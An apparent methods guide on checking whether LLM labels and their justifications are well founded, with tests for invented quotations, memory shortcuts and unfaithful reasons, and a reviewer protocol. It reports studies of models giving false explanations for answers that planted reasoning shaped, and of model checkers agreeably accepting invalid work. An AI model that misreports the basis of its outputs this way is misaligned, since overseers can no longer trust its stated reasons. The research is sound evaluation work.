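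Spitzer and colleagues attribute the benefit to radiologists checking the reasoning, but one of their results gives little support to this. In the step-by-step group, radiologists followed 90.8% of correct diagnoses that came with a correct explanation and 94.0% of those whose explanation contained errors. The errors don't seem to have made the radiologists more cautious, perhaps because they recognised the right diagnosis without needing the explanation.

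A more direct test keeps the model's answer the same and changes only the explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes such a test in 10 cases. Clinicians first chose an insulin dose on their own, reconsidered it after seeing the AI's recommendation, and then, without warning, saw the recommendation with a deliberately faulty explanation. Researchers could test labels the same way by attaching a false reason to some correct labels and a persuasive one to some wrong labels, then comparing the reviewers' answers with those of people who saw the same labels without reasons.

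## How can an unfounded justification be detected?

A justification can be unfounded in four ways, and each calls for a different test. The Air Canada case supplies an example of each:

| What is wrong | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The quoted evidence does not exist | The model quotes a sentence about an invented refund policy, but no report contains it | Search the source for the quotation |
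| The evidence exists but does not support the label | The model chooses 7.3 and quotes the tribunal on the airline's lack of care | Check each claim against the passage and the codebook |
| The label comes from memory | A report mentions only a complaint about Air Canada's chatbot, and the model answers "false information" because it remembers the ruling | Hide the name and allow the answer "cannot be determined" |
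| The stated reason did not produce the label | The model cites the misled passenger, but would choose the same label if the report mentioned no passenger | Change the cited evidence and run the model again |

Software can search every item for quotations with almost no effort, so it makes sense to do that first. The other tests require people's time or extra model runs, so most projects can use them only on a sample and on the labels that matter most.

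### Quotations that do not exist

Models sometimes cite things that aren't there. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), language models commented on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts judged 5,973 comments from six of the models and found 453 invalid, including 91 that referred to code that did not exist in the student's program. When such a comment names a missing variable or function, a text search can detect the error.

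For labels, the test works like this:

1. Instruct the model to copy its evidence word for word and to say where in the item it occurs.
2. Remove differences that don't matter, such as line breaks and the style of quotation marks, from both the quotation and the source.
3. Search for the quotation in the item itself, leaving out the codebook and the rest of the prompt.
4. Void the label if nothing matches, and send near matches to a person.

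A person needs to check near matches because models often copy imperfectly. In the Python study, models also checked one another's comments and had to repeat each comment with their verdict. Software could not use 9.7% of the verdicts, in many cases because the repeated comment or its line number didn't match the original. Approximate matching and other repairs reduced this to 3.5%. Approximate matching is a sensible way to recover a verdict, but it is risky for checking evidence, because a program that tolerates small differences would accept "the airline did not honour the fare" as a copy of "the airline did honour the fare".

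An exact match proves only that the quoted words are in the source. The model may have quoted an allegation that the article later refutes, or a phrase so short that it would appear in almost any report. Some correct labels also have no supporting passage to quote. The label "no injury" may be correct for a report that never mentions an injury, but a strict quotation rule would reject it.

### Evidence that does not support the label

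A model's justification can cite a detail that is present in the input but doesn't support the label. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an image would persuade people to follow a message. For the message "Make coffee at home", one model called an image persuasive because it showed a well-equipped kitchen with a coffee machine. The image did show a coffee machine, but people had rated it unpersuasive. The model had treated an object related to the message as proof that the image was persuasive. A labelling model makes the same kind of mistake if it labels a report "AI system failure" because the report mentions an AI system.

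To catch this, a reviewer can take the justification apart:

1. Split it into separate claims.
2. Look up each claim in the item and mark it as supported, contradicted or not mentioned.
3. Strike out every claim that the item doesn't support.
4. Give the remaining claims and the codebook to someone who hasn't seen the label, and ask which labels they would justify.

The final step matters because a reader who already knows the label tends to see how the claims could lead to it. If the remaining claims fit two labels equally well, the justification gives no reason to prefer one.

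Lee and colleagues tested separately whether a reason was true of the image and whether the label followed from the reason. GPT-5 matched people's answers 99.6% of the time on whether the label followed, but its kappa with the human majority was only 0.145 on whether the reason was true of the image. The researchers then rewrote the instructions, added five worked examples and switched to GPT-6 Astra, which together raised kappa to 0.418.

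The gap is understandable, because a reviewer can usually tell from the reason alone whether the label follows from it, but has to go back to the source to check whether the reason is true. A model that writes three sentences praising an image, for example, rarely goes on to call it unpersuasive. A reviewer who reads justifications without opening the items therefore makes only the easier check, and would have accepted the justification in the coffee machine example.

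Checking claims one by one won't reveal what the model left out. Every claim may be accurate while the item contains stronger evidence for another label, so the reviewer has to read the whole item at least once, not just the passages the model cites.

### Labels that come from memory

Suppose a text mentions a famous singer but says nothing about her work, and the codebook asks for the occupation that the text states or implies. A model that answers "entertainment" is right about the singer and wrong about the text. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, call this a *memory shortcut*. They separate two questions that validation studies usually merge:

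| | True of the famous person | False of the famous person |
|---|---|---|
| The text supports the label | Valid label | Valid label, although the text is mistaken or describes a namesake |
| The text does not support the label | Memory shortcut | Invention |

Their experiment used the names of 995 people with heavily viewed Wikipedia articles. For each name, they wrote short texts about an ordinary person with that name. Some texts contradicted the facts about the celebrity, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others mentioned only a hobby. Three models labelled the person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender, with instructions to use only what the text stated or clearly implied and to answer "cannot be determined" otherwise. The models also labelled copies of each text that replaced the celebrity's name with one of up to four others: one with the same first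 name, one with the same surname, one with a single letter changed and one unrelated.

When a text contradicted the facts, no model gave the celebrity's real details. When the text was silent, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the celebrity's real occupation 17.0% of the time, age bracket 14.9% and country 6.8%, but it never did so for the unrelated names. Sharing only a first name or surname with the celebrity had no effect, so the model was recalling a particular person rather than guessing from the sound of a name. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always answered "cannot be determined" on these three questions, although they recognised 93% and 99% of the celebrities.

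One text said that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden. GPT-5.6 Luna chose "entertainment" and wrote that she "is identified as an entertainer", but nothing in the text identifies her as one. The justification reads like a report of the text, and a reviewer who knows the singer could easily accept it.

Ordinary validation is poor at finding such labels. Of the 359 specific occupations, ages and countries that GPT-5.6 Luna gave for celebrities in silent texts, 354 were true of the celebrity, so checking them against an encyclopedia would show 98.6% accuracy. Wang and Song add that the labels agree with human coders who are free to use their own knowledge. That is plausible, since a coder who recognises the name knows the same facts, but they didn't test it, as their experiment had no human coders.

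The instructions made a large difference. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the remembered occupation when one sentence in the prompt changed:

| Added to the prompt | Remembered occupations in silent texts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.0% |
| Work as fast as possible | 20.0% |
| Experts will check the labels, and inaccurate annotators will lose their place | 25.7% |
| A bonus for every answer other than "cannot be determined" | 29.3% |
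| The person may share a name with a celebrity but is not that celebrity | 0% |

The bonus obviously encourages guessing. The threat is more worrying, because a researcher might add something like it with good intentions. It makes accuracy the goal without defining it as fidelity to the text, and the remembered labels were accurate in the everyday sense. A labelling prompt should define a correct answer as one the item supports, and should not make "cannot be determined" look like a failure.

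Researchers can test their own data by comparing labels with and without names:

1. Run each item as it stands, with "cannot be determined" among the permitted answers.
2. Replace every name with a neutral placeholder and run it again in a new session.
3. Where the two labels differ, look for evidence in the text that supports the unmasked label.
4. If there is none, keep the masked label.

When Wang and Song's texts did not state a person's occupation, age or country, masking reduced the number of answers the models gave from memory to zero. Masking also raised accuracy on texts that stated the gender to 100% for all three models, because the models then relied on pronouns. The reminder about celebrities lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on those texts from 85.9% to 77.7%.

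A difference between the two runs doesn't prove that the model remembered anything. The comparison flagged 6.3% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's outputs, although that model never used a remembered occupation, age or country. In some of them, it probably guessed gender from first names. Conversely, a model can recognise a masked item from other details. A report about an airline chatbot, a bereavement fare and a small-claims tribunal still describes a well-known case after Air Canada's name is removed. Wang and Song's texts about choirs and gardens contained no such clues, so masking will probably work less well on real news reports. Masking is also useless when the codebook asks who was involved.

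All three models would have passed Wang and Song's test if it had used only texts that contradicted the facts, so a validation set also needs items that name a well-known person or firm and say nothing relevant about them. A model that passes when assigning categories can still be influenced by a name when assigning scores. When the models rated job applicants described only by their hobbies, a celebrity's name raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's leadership rating by 0.28 points on a ten-point scale, from an average of 1.08, even though that model had never filled in a remembered occupation. Famous company names could similarly affect severity ratings for incidents, but the study didn't test this.

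### Reasons that did not produce the label

A test of whether the cited evidence mattered has four steps:

1. Find the evidence that the justification cites, including every place where the item repeats it.
2. Write a version of the item in which that evidence is missing or reversed, and a control version with a change of similar size to an unrelated detail.
3. Run the model several times on the original and on both versions, always in a new session.
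4. Compare the labels and the reasons.

If removing the cited evidence changes the label, and the label stays the same in the control version, the evidence probably mattered. If the label stays the same after the removal and the model cites something else, the original reason wasn't necessary, although it may have been one of several sufficient reasons. If an unrelated detail changes the label and the new reason doesn't mention that detail, the reason is at best incomplete.

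Lee and colleagues did this with images. GPT-5 turned each reason into an editing instruction, another model altered the picture to weaken the cited evidence, and the researchers checked whether the original model became less confident in its label. They tested four small models before and after training them on reasons that larger models had written and that covered evidence for and against each image. Training raised the share of reasons that were true of the image from 61.5% to 79.3% on average. But it also made the labels less sensitive to the evidence the reasons cited, especially for one of the four models, so the reasons became worse explanations of the models' decisions.

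This result is less certain than it looks. People judged that only 74.9% of the edits had shifted the image's persuasiveness in the intended direction, and the test counted any fall in confidence, however slight. Text is easier to edit cleanly than a picture, so the method should be more reliable for incident reports or transcripts, as long as the editor removes every mention of the evidence and keeps the passage natural.

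### Changing a cue that should not matter

The opposite experiment keeps the evidence the same and changes something irrelevant. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five small open models which of two summaries of a document was better, and why. For most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people compared the pairs of summaries for 100 documents, and one judged 94 pairs to be ties while the other judged 92 to be ties.

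Only the displayed source of the summaries changed. In one condition, the judge saw no source. In another, tags attributed the first summary to a language model and the second to a traditional summarising program. In the other conditions, the researchers swapped the tags, replaced them with meaningless badges, or showed the swapped tags first and corrected them afterwards. Since the summaries stayed the same, a judge that relied on the texts would have given the same verdict and reasons in every condition.

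They also compared three ways of asking for the verdict. The judge could give it directly with a short explanation, consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first, or follow a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference. In that procedure the judge writes notes with quotations on each criterion, can't change them afterwards, and has to score the summaries from the notes alone. These are the verdicts of one judge, Gemma-2-9B, on 1,000 pairs, given as wins for the first summary, wins for the second, and ties:

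| How the judge reached its verdict | No source shown | Source shown | Sources swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 540 / 460 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 800 / 200 / 0 |
| Criteria first | 97 / 63 / 840 | 680 / 105 / 215 | 683 / 107 / 210 |
| Fixed notes first | 34 / 29 / 937 | 39 / 36 / 925 | 39 / 38 / 923 |

Showing a source clearly changed the verdicts, though it's less clear why. The first summary kept winning after the tags were swapped, whereas a judge that preferred whatever was attributed to a language model would have switched to the second. The other four judges showed the same pattern. The tags didn't steer the judges towards a particular source, so the experiment is better evidence of instability than of a bias in favour of language models.

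The evidence about the explanations is weaker still. Tapwal and colleagues report that the explanations changed a great deal even when the verdict stayed the same, with a distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their formula is:

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

A distance of 0.75 corresponds to a cosine similarity of −0.5. This would make two explanations of the same verdict nearly opposite, which is hard to believe for two short paragraphs about the same summaries. The experiment also measured how often an explanation leaned towards the description of the favoured tag. Even the most susceptible judge scored about 0.43, below the 0.5 expected if explanations leaned neither way. The experiment shows that irrelevant tags can change a judge's decisions, but it doesn't establish how much the judge then adjusted its explanations to fit.

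Fixing the notes in advance made the verdicts more stable. When the judges saw swapped tags and then the corrected ones, they changed 76–85% of their direct verdicts but only 5–22% of those based on fixed notes. Most of these stable verdicts were ties, though, which were the right answer for nearly all the pairs, so a judge that always answered "tie" would have had a perfect stability score. The test therefore doesn't show whether the procedure also keeps verdicts stable when one candidate really is better. When the judge thought about criteria first but the evidence wasn't fixed, its verdicts changed almost as often as its direct ones (middle row of the table), which rules out that simpler remedy.

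In a labelling project, suitable cues to change include the order of the categories in the prompt, the name of the newspaper and the label an earlier annotator chose. This test reveals a cue's influence only if researchers think to change that cue. A label that stays the same when the newspaper changes could still depend on the length of the article.

### Asking the model why

A much easier check would be to ask the model whether a particular reason influenced it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted a reason to test how far such answers can be trusted. They gave 50 requests to three open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each request was for a list with one near-certain member, such as Einstein in a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century.

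The researchers inserted a sentence giving a reason to avoid Einstein into the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. Some reasons were extreme, such as hatred for humans, and others were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. Afterwards the researchers asked why Einstein wasn't on the list.

| Model | Lists with the expected item: nothing planted | Extreme reason planted | Plausible reason planted | Model acknowledged the extreme reason | Model acknowledged the plausible reason |
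|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The written reasoning had a strong effect on the answer, which is encouraging for monitoring it. The later explanations were far less informative. Instead of the planted reason, the models typically gave a respectable one, such as wanting a diversity of scientific fields. A reader who saw only the list and the explanation would have had no cause for suspicion.

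Some of these rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues counted an acknowledgement only if the model restated the planted reason and presented it as its own. They also describe asking the follow-up question about all 30,000 lists made with a planted reason, apparently including those that still contained the expected item. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 43.6% of the lists with a plausible reason. If those lists are in the total, its acknowledgement rate for lists that omitted the item could be as high as 63%. The rates for extreme reasons would still be low, since every model acknowledged fewer than one in five.

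The task was also quite different from labelling, and a planted command to leave something out is more obvious than the influences on an ordinary label. Still, there is little reason to expect a model that can't report an explicit sentence in its own reasoning to report a subtler influence. Reviewers should treat an answer to "why did you choose this label?" as a new justification to check against the item. The reasoning the model wrote before the label is better evidence of what it did, and changing the item to see whether the label changes is better still.

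### Can a second model do the checking?

People can't apply these tests to thousands of justifications, but a model used in their place may accept most of the unfounded ones. In the Python study, Jain and colleagues had 14 models judge whether comments on the students' code were valid. The instructions told the models to find the student's mistakes, compare the code with a corrected version and write a short analysis before each verdict. Most models accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. The researchers call this *agreeableness bias*.

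Accuracy hides the problem because most comments were valid. Suppose a validator accepts 96% of valid comments, rejects 25% of invalid ones, and reads 1,000 comments of which 75 are invalid, about the same share as in the study:

| | Valid comments | Invalid comments |
|---|---|---|
| Validator accepts | 888 | 56 |
| Validator rejects | 37 | 19 |

The validator classifies 907 of the 1,000 comments correctly, fewer than the 925 it would get right by accepting them all. Only a third of the comments it rejects are invalid, and it accepts three-quarters of the invalid ones.

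Adding validators had limited benefit. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid comments (about 29% according to a figure caption), and only 2% were caught by every validator. If each validator had independently caught 25% of the invalid comments, all 14 would have missed only about 2% (0.75¹⁴). Even at 15% each, they would all have missed only about 10%. The validators evidently shared blind spots, as models do when they repeat one another's labelling errors.

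A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment when at least four of the 14 validators rejected it raised this to 30.9%, while accepting 95.5% of the valid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments of any single validator, 53.5%, but it also accepted the fewest valid ones, 83.8%.

If researchers want only the share of valid comments, they can correct for the bias:

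share accepted = valid share × acceptance rate for valid comments + invalid share × acceptance rate for invalid comments

In the example, the validator accepts 94.4% of comments. Solving the equation with acceptance rates of 0.96 and 0.75 recovers the true valid share of 92.5%, but an error of one percentage point in the share accepted moves the estimate by almost five points. Jain and colleagues fitted all 14 validators together, using fully human-checked comments from five models, and estimated the share for a sixth model to within 1.2 percentage points. A reviewer can't tell from this or any other corrected rate which comments are invalid.

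Newer models may err in the other direction. When GPT-6 Astra checked whether reasons were true of an image, 78.6% of its disagreements with people came from rejecting a reason that most of them had accepted. People had accepted 96.4% of the reasons it passed. A strict checker like this could approve the easy cases and leave the rest to people, but the benefit depends on how many of the reasons were bad. If people would have accepted 95% of all the reasons, raising that to 96.4% by using the checker adds almost nothing. The two studies also used different instructions and tasks, so the change can't be attributed to newer models alone. Researchers need to measure a checker's errors on valid and invalid justifications separately, for their own task.

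### When the checker reads the first model's reason

A checker that sees the first model's argument may be persuaded by it, much as people are. Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI Annotation Orchestration*, showed a second model the first model's argument, but their design can't show whether it was persuaded. Three models labelled messages that tutors had sent during 30 online mathematics sessions, assigning one of 11 teaching moves, such as giving praise or a hint. A verifier then read the message, the codebook, the label and the first model's reason, and either kept or changed the label.

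Without verification, the average kappa with the reference labels was 0.32. It rose to 0.44 when a different model checked the label and to 0.64 when the model checked its own. Some pairs of models did better than self-checking on certain teaching moves, while others lowered agreement.

Models gained most from checking themselves, which is surprising because a model tends to repeat its own errors. Perhaps the second pass worked as a fresh attempt with closer attention to the codebook, and the reason given for the first label played no part. To test this, the researchers would have needed two more groups, one of verifiers that saw the label without the reason and one of models that labelled the message again.

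The reference labels are another difficulty. One researcher and the model Gemini 2.5 Flash each labelled all 1,881 messages, and a second person settled the 501 disagreements without knowing the source of each label. That person chose Gemini's label 53% of the time. The reference labels therefore match Gemini's on the 1,380 messages where it agreed with the researcher and on about 267 of the others, or 88% in all. Yet when Gemini labelled the messages for the experiment, it did no better than the other two models before verification. It probably worked under different conditions the second time, such as a different prompt or way of dividing the transcripts. Some of the gain from verification may therefore only make up for an unusually poor first pass. Because Gemini helped produce the reference labels, higher agreement with them is also partly agreement with a model.

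Until someone runs the missing comparisons, it is safer for the second model to label the item without seeing the first model's label or reason, and only then check that reason against the text. It should also work from a masked version of the text where possible. All three models in Wang and Song's study recognised over 90% of the celebrities, so a second model is likely to recognise Sheryl Crow as a singer and may accept that claim even though it is not in the text.

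### When a supported justification accompanies a wrong label

Models can write a justification for almost any label. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) gave four open models 500 pairs of sentences in which the second sentence might follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. They asked the models to write every distinct explanation they could for each of these three labels, but allowed them to decline if a label had no reasonable justification. The models hardly ever declined, and on average explained between 2.87 and 3 labels per pair, while four human experts had together explained 1.76.

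The models then scored from 0 to 1 how well each explanation supported its label. Average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.85 when the models were shown one explanation at a time, but from 0.50 to 0.73 when they were shown all their own explanations for the pair together. An explanation evidently seems stronger when it is shown without the alternatives, as it usually is to reviewers.

Comparing explanations lowered the scores but didn't make them reliable for finding wrong labels. Zuo and colleagues ranked the human experts' labels by how poorly the models had scored the explanations for them, then examined the 100 lowest-scoring labels. In the best of 12 combinations of model and method, the experts had themselves withdrawn 31 of these on reflection, compared with about 15 expected from a random ranking. A reviewer could use such scores to decide what to read first, but the experts would still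 stand by most of the flagged labels.

Sometimes an item supports two labels equally well, and researchers can choose between them only by using the codebook. Suppose a model files the Air Canada case under 7.3 and quotes the chatbot's wrong answer as evidence of unreliability. The quotation is accurate, and the argument doesn't depend on outside knowledge. If the researchers deleted the wrong answer from the report, the label would probably change, as it should. The justification would pass all four tests, but the label would still be wrong under the tie-breaking rule.

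## How can reviewer agreement be measured without inflating it?

Researchers can use a *two-stage review*, in which the reviewer first labels the item without seeing the model's label or justification, and the software locks that answer. The software then reveals both, and the reviewer may submit a different answer. Researchers calculate agreement from the locked answers and use the later ones to study how reviewers respond to the justification.

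### 100 agent runs, judged before and after

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a version of this design to check a model judge in *RITE*, a benchmark of e-commerce tasks that AI agents work through by calling software tools. In some runs, they planted a plausible but wrong value in the agent's tool results, which they call a silent error. In one case, an entry in a user's reading history was about cats instead of stocks, and the agent then recommended keywords for cat supplies. In other runs, the tool visibly failed or the value was correct. The model GLM-5 judged whether the final answer solved the task, and a second automatic label recorded whether the agent had noticed an anomaly and acted on it.

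Six university participants checked 100 runs, with three people checking each run. They saw the task, the correct evidence and the full record of the run, and answered both questions before seeing the automatic labels. The interface then showed them those labels and the reasons for them. Participants marked each label "agree", "disagree" or "unsure", but did not label the run again.

The human majority judged 89 runs solved and the model judge 69. The published precision and recall give the full breakdown:

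| | Human majority: solved | Human majority: not solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: solved | 67 | 2 | 69 |
| Judge: not solved | 22 | 9 | 31 |
| Total | 89 | 11 | 100 |

Blind agreement was 76%, with a kappa of 0.32. People almost always passed the runs that the judge passed, but they also passed 22 of the 31 runs that it failed. On whether the agent had noticed an anomaly, blind agreement was 87%, with a kappa of 0.74.

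After the reveal, participants agreed with 84% of the judge's verdicts and 89% of the labels for noticing. These figures aren't directly comparable with the blind ones, because they count 300 individual responses, while the blind figures count one majority vote per run. The published results do show that between 208 and 248 individual blind answers matched the judge. All three participants gave the same answer on 80 runs and split two to one on the other 20. If the majority sided with the judge on every split run, 76 × 3 − 20 = 208 answers matched. If the majority opposed the judge on every split run, 76 × 3 + 20 = 248 did.

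Individual reviewers' blind agreement with the judge was therefore between 69% and 83%, and after the reveal they agreed in 252 responses. In at least 4 responses, and possibly more than 40, reviewers accepted a verdict they had contradicted before reading the judge's reason.

Zhang and colleagues treat only the blind stage as their primary validation, because the revealed reasons may have influenced the later responses. This is the right choice, since it is much easier to accept a verdict once someone has explained it than to reach it independently. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants sometimes accepted broadly responsive answers, while the judge required support for every important claim. The study can't distinguish participants who changed to the judge's verdict because they recognised that the stricter standard was correct from those who simply found the reason convincing.

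The benchmark's main result may also depend on the judge's standard. By the judge's verdicts, silent errors cut agents' success to about 42% of its normal level. Zhang and colleagues defend the judge's strictness partly by arguing that it applied the same criterion in every condition. But 37 of the 100 runs contained a silent error, and the participants, labeling blind, failed only 11 runs by majority vote, so they must have passed at least 26 of the 37 (70%). By their standard, silent errors reduced success by at most 30% in this sample. Reporting blind agreement separately for each condition would show how much of the published drop depends on the judge's standard.

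The sample may be unusual. Given the judge's published success rates, a random sample with this mix of conditions should contain about 53 runs that the judge passed, but this one contained 69. A gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 1,000 samples. The 70% figure and the agreement rates may therefore not hold for the whole benchmark.

The reveal also seems, from the description, to have followed each run, so participants could learn the judge's standards from early runs and apply them in later "blind" answers. Finishing all the blind labels before revealing anything avoids this, although reviewers then have to reread the items.

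### What a change of mind means

A reviewer who switches to the model's label may be correcting a mistake or giving up a correct answer. To tell which, researchers need items whose correct labels they already know.

Suppose reviewers label 200 such items, with the same accuracies as in the earlier yes-or-no example (80% for the model and 90% for blind reviewers). They agree with the model on 148 items, which leaves 52 disagreements:

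| Blind disagreement | Items | Reviewer switches to the model's label | Effect of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is right | 16 | 12 | Towards the truth |
| The reviewer is right | 36 | 8 | Away from the truth |

Agreement rises from 74% to 84%, but accuracy rises only from 90% to 92%. Reporting only the final agreement would count all 20 switches in the model's favor, including the 8 that made the labels worse.

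The two switching rates are more informative than the totals. These reviewers accepted 75% of the model's valid corrections and 22% of its invalid ones, so they could usually tell the two apart. If both rates had been 50%, the reviewers would have been accepting corrections regardless of whether they were valid.

### Planted errors and swapped reasons

The model's own mistakes may be too few, or too obvious, to measure persuasion well. Researchers can instead plant wrong labels on items whose correct labels they have settled in advance. They can also attach a reason written for one label to another, to find out whether reviewers read the reasons at all. The Air Canada case, where the tie-breaking rule makes 3.1 (false information) correct and 7.3 (lack of capability) wrong, could appear in four versions:

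| Version | What the reviewer sees after answering blind | What the responses measure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label, its own reason | 3.1, because the chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds | How often reviewers correct a slip |
| Correct label, swapped reason | 3.1, because the chatbot failed to perform its function reliably | Whether reviewers notice that a reason doesn't fit |
| Wrong label, no reason | 7.3 | The influence of the label alone |
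| Wrong label, fluent reason | 7.3, because the chatbot failed to perform its function reliably | The additional influence of the argument |

Reviewers should judge the label and the reason separately, because someone who knows that 3.1 is correct might accept it despite the swapped reason.

The planted reasons should resemble the model's real ones in length and style and rely on accurate quotations, because an absurd reason would only show that reviewers can spot absurdity. Researchers should also limit the number of planted errors, because reviewers who keep finding mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be in ordinary work. Before the review, researchers should tell reviewers that some labels are deliberately wrong, although this may also make them more careful. Afterwards, researchers must remove the planted labels from the dataset.

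Researchers should record what reviewers do as well as ask whether a reason influenced them, because the two can differ. In an experiment in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026), 529 people chose among coffees or hotels that matched their preferences equally well. When a model's explanation left out a sustainability feature, such as recyclable packaging, 51% chose a more sustainable option. This rose to 54% when the explanation plainly stated the feature and 69% when it presented the feature as a benefit. People found the plain statement more useful than no statement, yet it hardly changed what they chose. These choices have no correct answer, so the percentages don't carry over to labelling.

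Planted errors are also useful when real ones are rare. Halimeh and colleagues had a model judge check whether 790 explanations made sustainability claims that the product data didn't support, and it flagged six. Two researchers then checked 59 explanations without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with it on 98% and 100% of them. At the flagged rate, a sample of 59 would usually contain one unsupported claim or none. The check is good evidence that the judge raises few false alarms, but it barely tests whether the judge would catch an unsupported claim. Adding 20 explanations with false certifications would test that directly.

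### Estimating the deference rate

A two-stage review doesn't show how reviewers would behave if they saw the model's label from the start. People who have already committed to an answer may be less willing to give it up. To measure deference in open review, researchers need to randomly assign items to a blind arm and an open arm and have the same reviewers work on both.

With the agreement rates from the earlier example, 74% in the blind arm and 87% in the open arm, the deference rate is:

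d = (0.87 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.5

Showing the label halved disagreements, from 26% of items to 13%. Random assignment is essential because if the open arm happened to contain easier items, agreement would be higher there even without deference.

Estimating *d* requires a fairly large sample. With 300 items in each arm, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.65. With 50 in each, it would include zero, so the study couldn't show that reviewers deferred.

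In the same example, a deference rate of 0.5 raises reviewers' accuracy from 90% to 95% on items where the model is right, but lowers it from 90% to 45% on items where the model is wrong. Researchers should therefore determine the correct labels for at least some items in both arms and report results separately for items the model labeled correctly and incorrectly.

### Other safeguards and their costs

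People can also do all the work first and then have a model check it. For *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026), human reviewers extracted 2,507 comparisons between AI and other scientific methods from 268 papers. GPT-4 then located the supporting evidence, checked the numbers against the paper and indicated agreement or disagreement, and a person settled any differences. Manso and colleagues chose this "manual-first, LLM-second" order to avoid automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily.

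This order prevents the model from influencing the first answer, but it saves no human labour. Its only benefit is better accuracy, because the model can catch slips such as a miscopied number. Errors that the reviewer and the model both make still go unnoticed, and whoever settles their disagreements may still defer to the model after reading its justification.

Gao and colleagues used a default rule to limit the model's influence on their labels. Their annotators labelled the Duolingo sentences before anyone considered the model's output, and a senior expert reviewed some of the disagreements. If a case remained ambiguous, the annotator's label stood. This rule prevents a persuasive model justification from deciding close cases, but it also keeps some human mistakes. It doesn't remove the model's influence entirely, because experts wrote the labelling rules from patterns that a model had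 helped to summarise. Even blind reviewers may agree with a model partly because it helped to write their codebook.

Hiding which label came from the model takes little effort when two labels already exist, as in the study of cognitive distortions. It prevents reviewers from favouring a source, but they can still be drawn to whichever label they see. It also works less well when each label has a written reason, because the style can reveal whether a model wrote it. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), detection software identified all the AI-written text in a sample of 200 conversations and wrongly flagged about 10% of the human text. People may be worse at this than software, but a safe design also hides the reasons or puts them all in the same short format.

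When a model scores items, reviewers can compare pairs of them without seeing the scores. Kumar and colleagues showed 150 people pairs of supportive conversations and asked which would make someone feel more heard. People chose the conversation a model had scored higher 51% of the time when the scores differed by one point, 73% at five points and 93% at ten, so they evidently couldn't detect a one-point difference. Such comparisons can validate a ranking, but they can't show whether a particular score is right.

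Showing the model's evidence without its verdict is a compromise for items that take a long time to read. It did no measurable harm in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, but reviewers may still overlook passages that the model didn't select. The approach is therefore better suited to correcting labels than to estimating how many are wrong.

### A protocol for 2,000 labels

Suppose a model has labelled 2,000 incident reports, and a team has four practitioners, the authors of the codebook and an independent adjudicator. The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advise researchers to plan human validation early and, where applicable, to calculate the sample size they need. The team could divide the reports like this:

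| Part | Reports | Who reviews them, and how | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning set | 100, at random | The codebook's authors settle the labels and revise the prompt | To improve the prompt and supply planted items |
| Blind arm | 300, at random | One practitioner labels each report blind, then sees the model's label and reason; a second does the same for 100 of them | To estimate the error rate and blind agreement |
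| Open arm | 300, at random | One practitioner sees the model's label and reason from the start | To estimate the deference rate |
| Uncertain labels | 200 with the highest uncertainty scores among the rest | One practitioner labels each report blind | To correct likely errors |
| Unreviewed labels | 1,100 | Nobody | To save time |

The review would then proceed as follows:

1. The codebook's authors finish revising the prompt and freeze it. The model labels the other 1,900 reports again with the final version.
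2. The authors choose 60 reports from the tuning set with clear correct labels and prepare the four versions described above. Each practitioner gets all 60, and each report appears in a different version for each practitioner.
3. The practitioners label the blind arm, the uncertain reports and the 60 planted items in a shuffled order, without any model output.
4. The software locks these answers. It then reveals the model's labels and reasons for the blind arm, and the prepared ones for the planted items. Practitioners may change their answers, and the software keeps both.
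5. The practitioners review the open arm.
6. The adjudicator labels every report in the blind arm on which a practitioner and the model disagreed, plus 50 on which they agreed, without seeing any earlier label.

Step 6 includes reports on which the practitioners and the model agree, to catch errors they share. If they agree on 222 of the 300 reports and the adjudicator checks 50 of those, each checked report counts as about 4.4 reports in the estimated error rate.

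The planted items yield 60 responses per version, which is enough to detect a large effect of the argument, such as practitioners accepting 35% of wrong labels with an argument and 15% without one, but not enough to distinguish 25% from 15%. With only four practitioners, one suggestible person could account for much of the effect, so the team should look at each person's results.

Doing the open arm last keeps the blind answers independent, but the practitioners will have had more practice by then. This could change how often they agree with the model, so the deference rate is only approximate.

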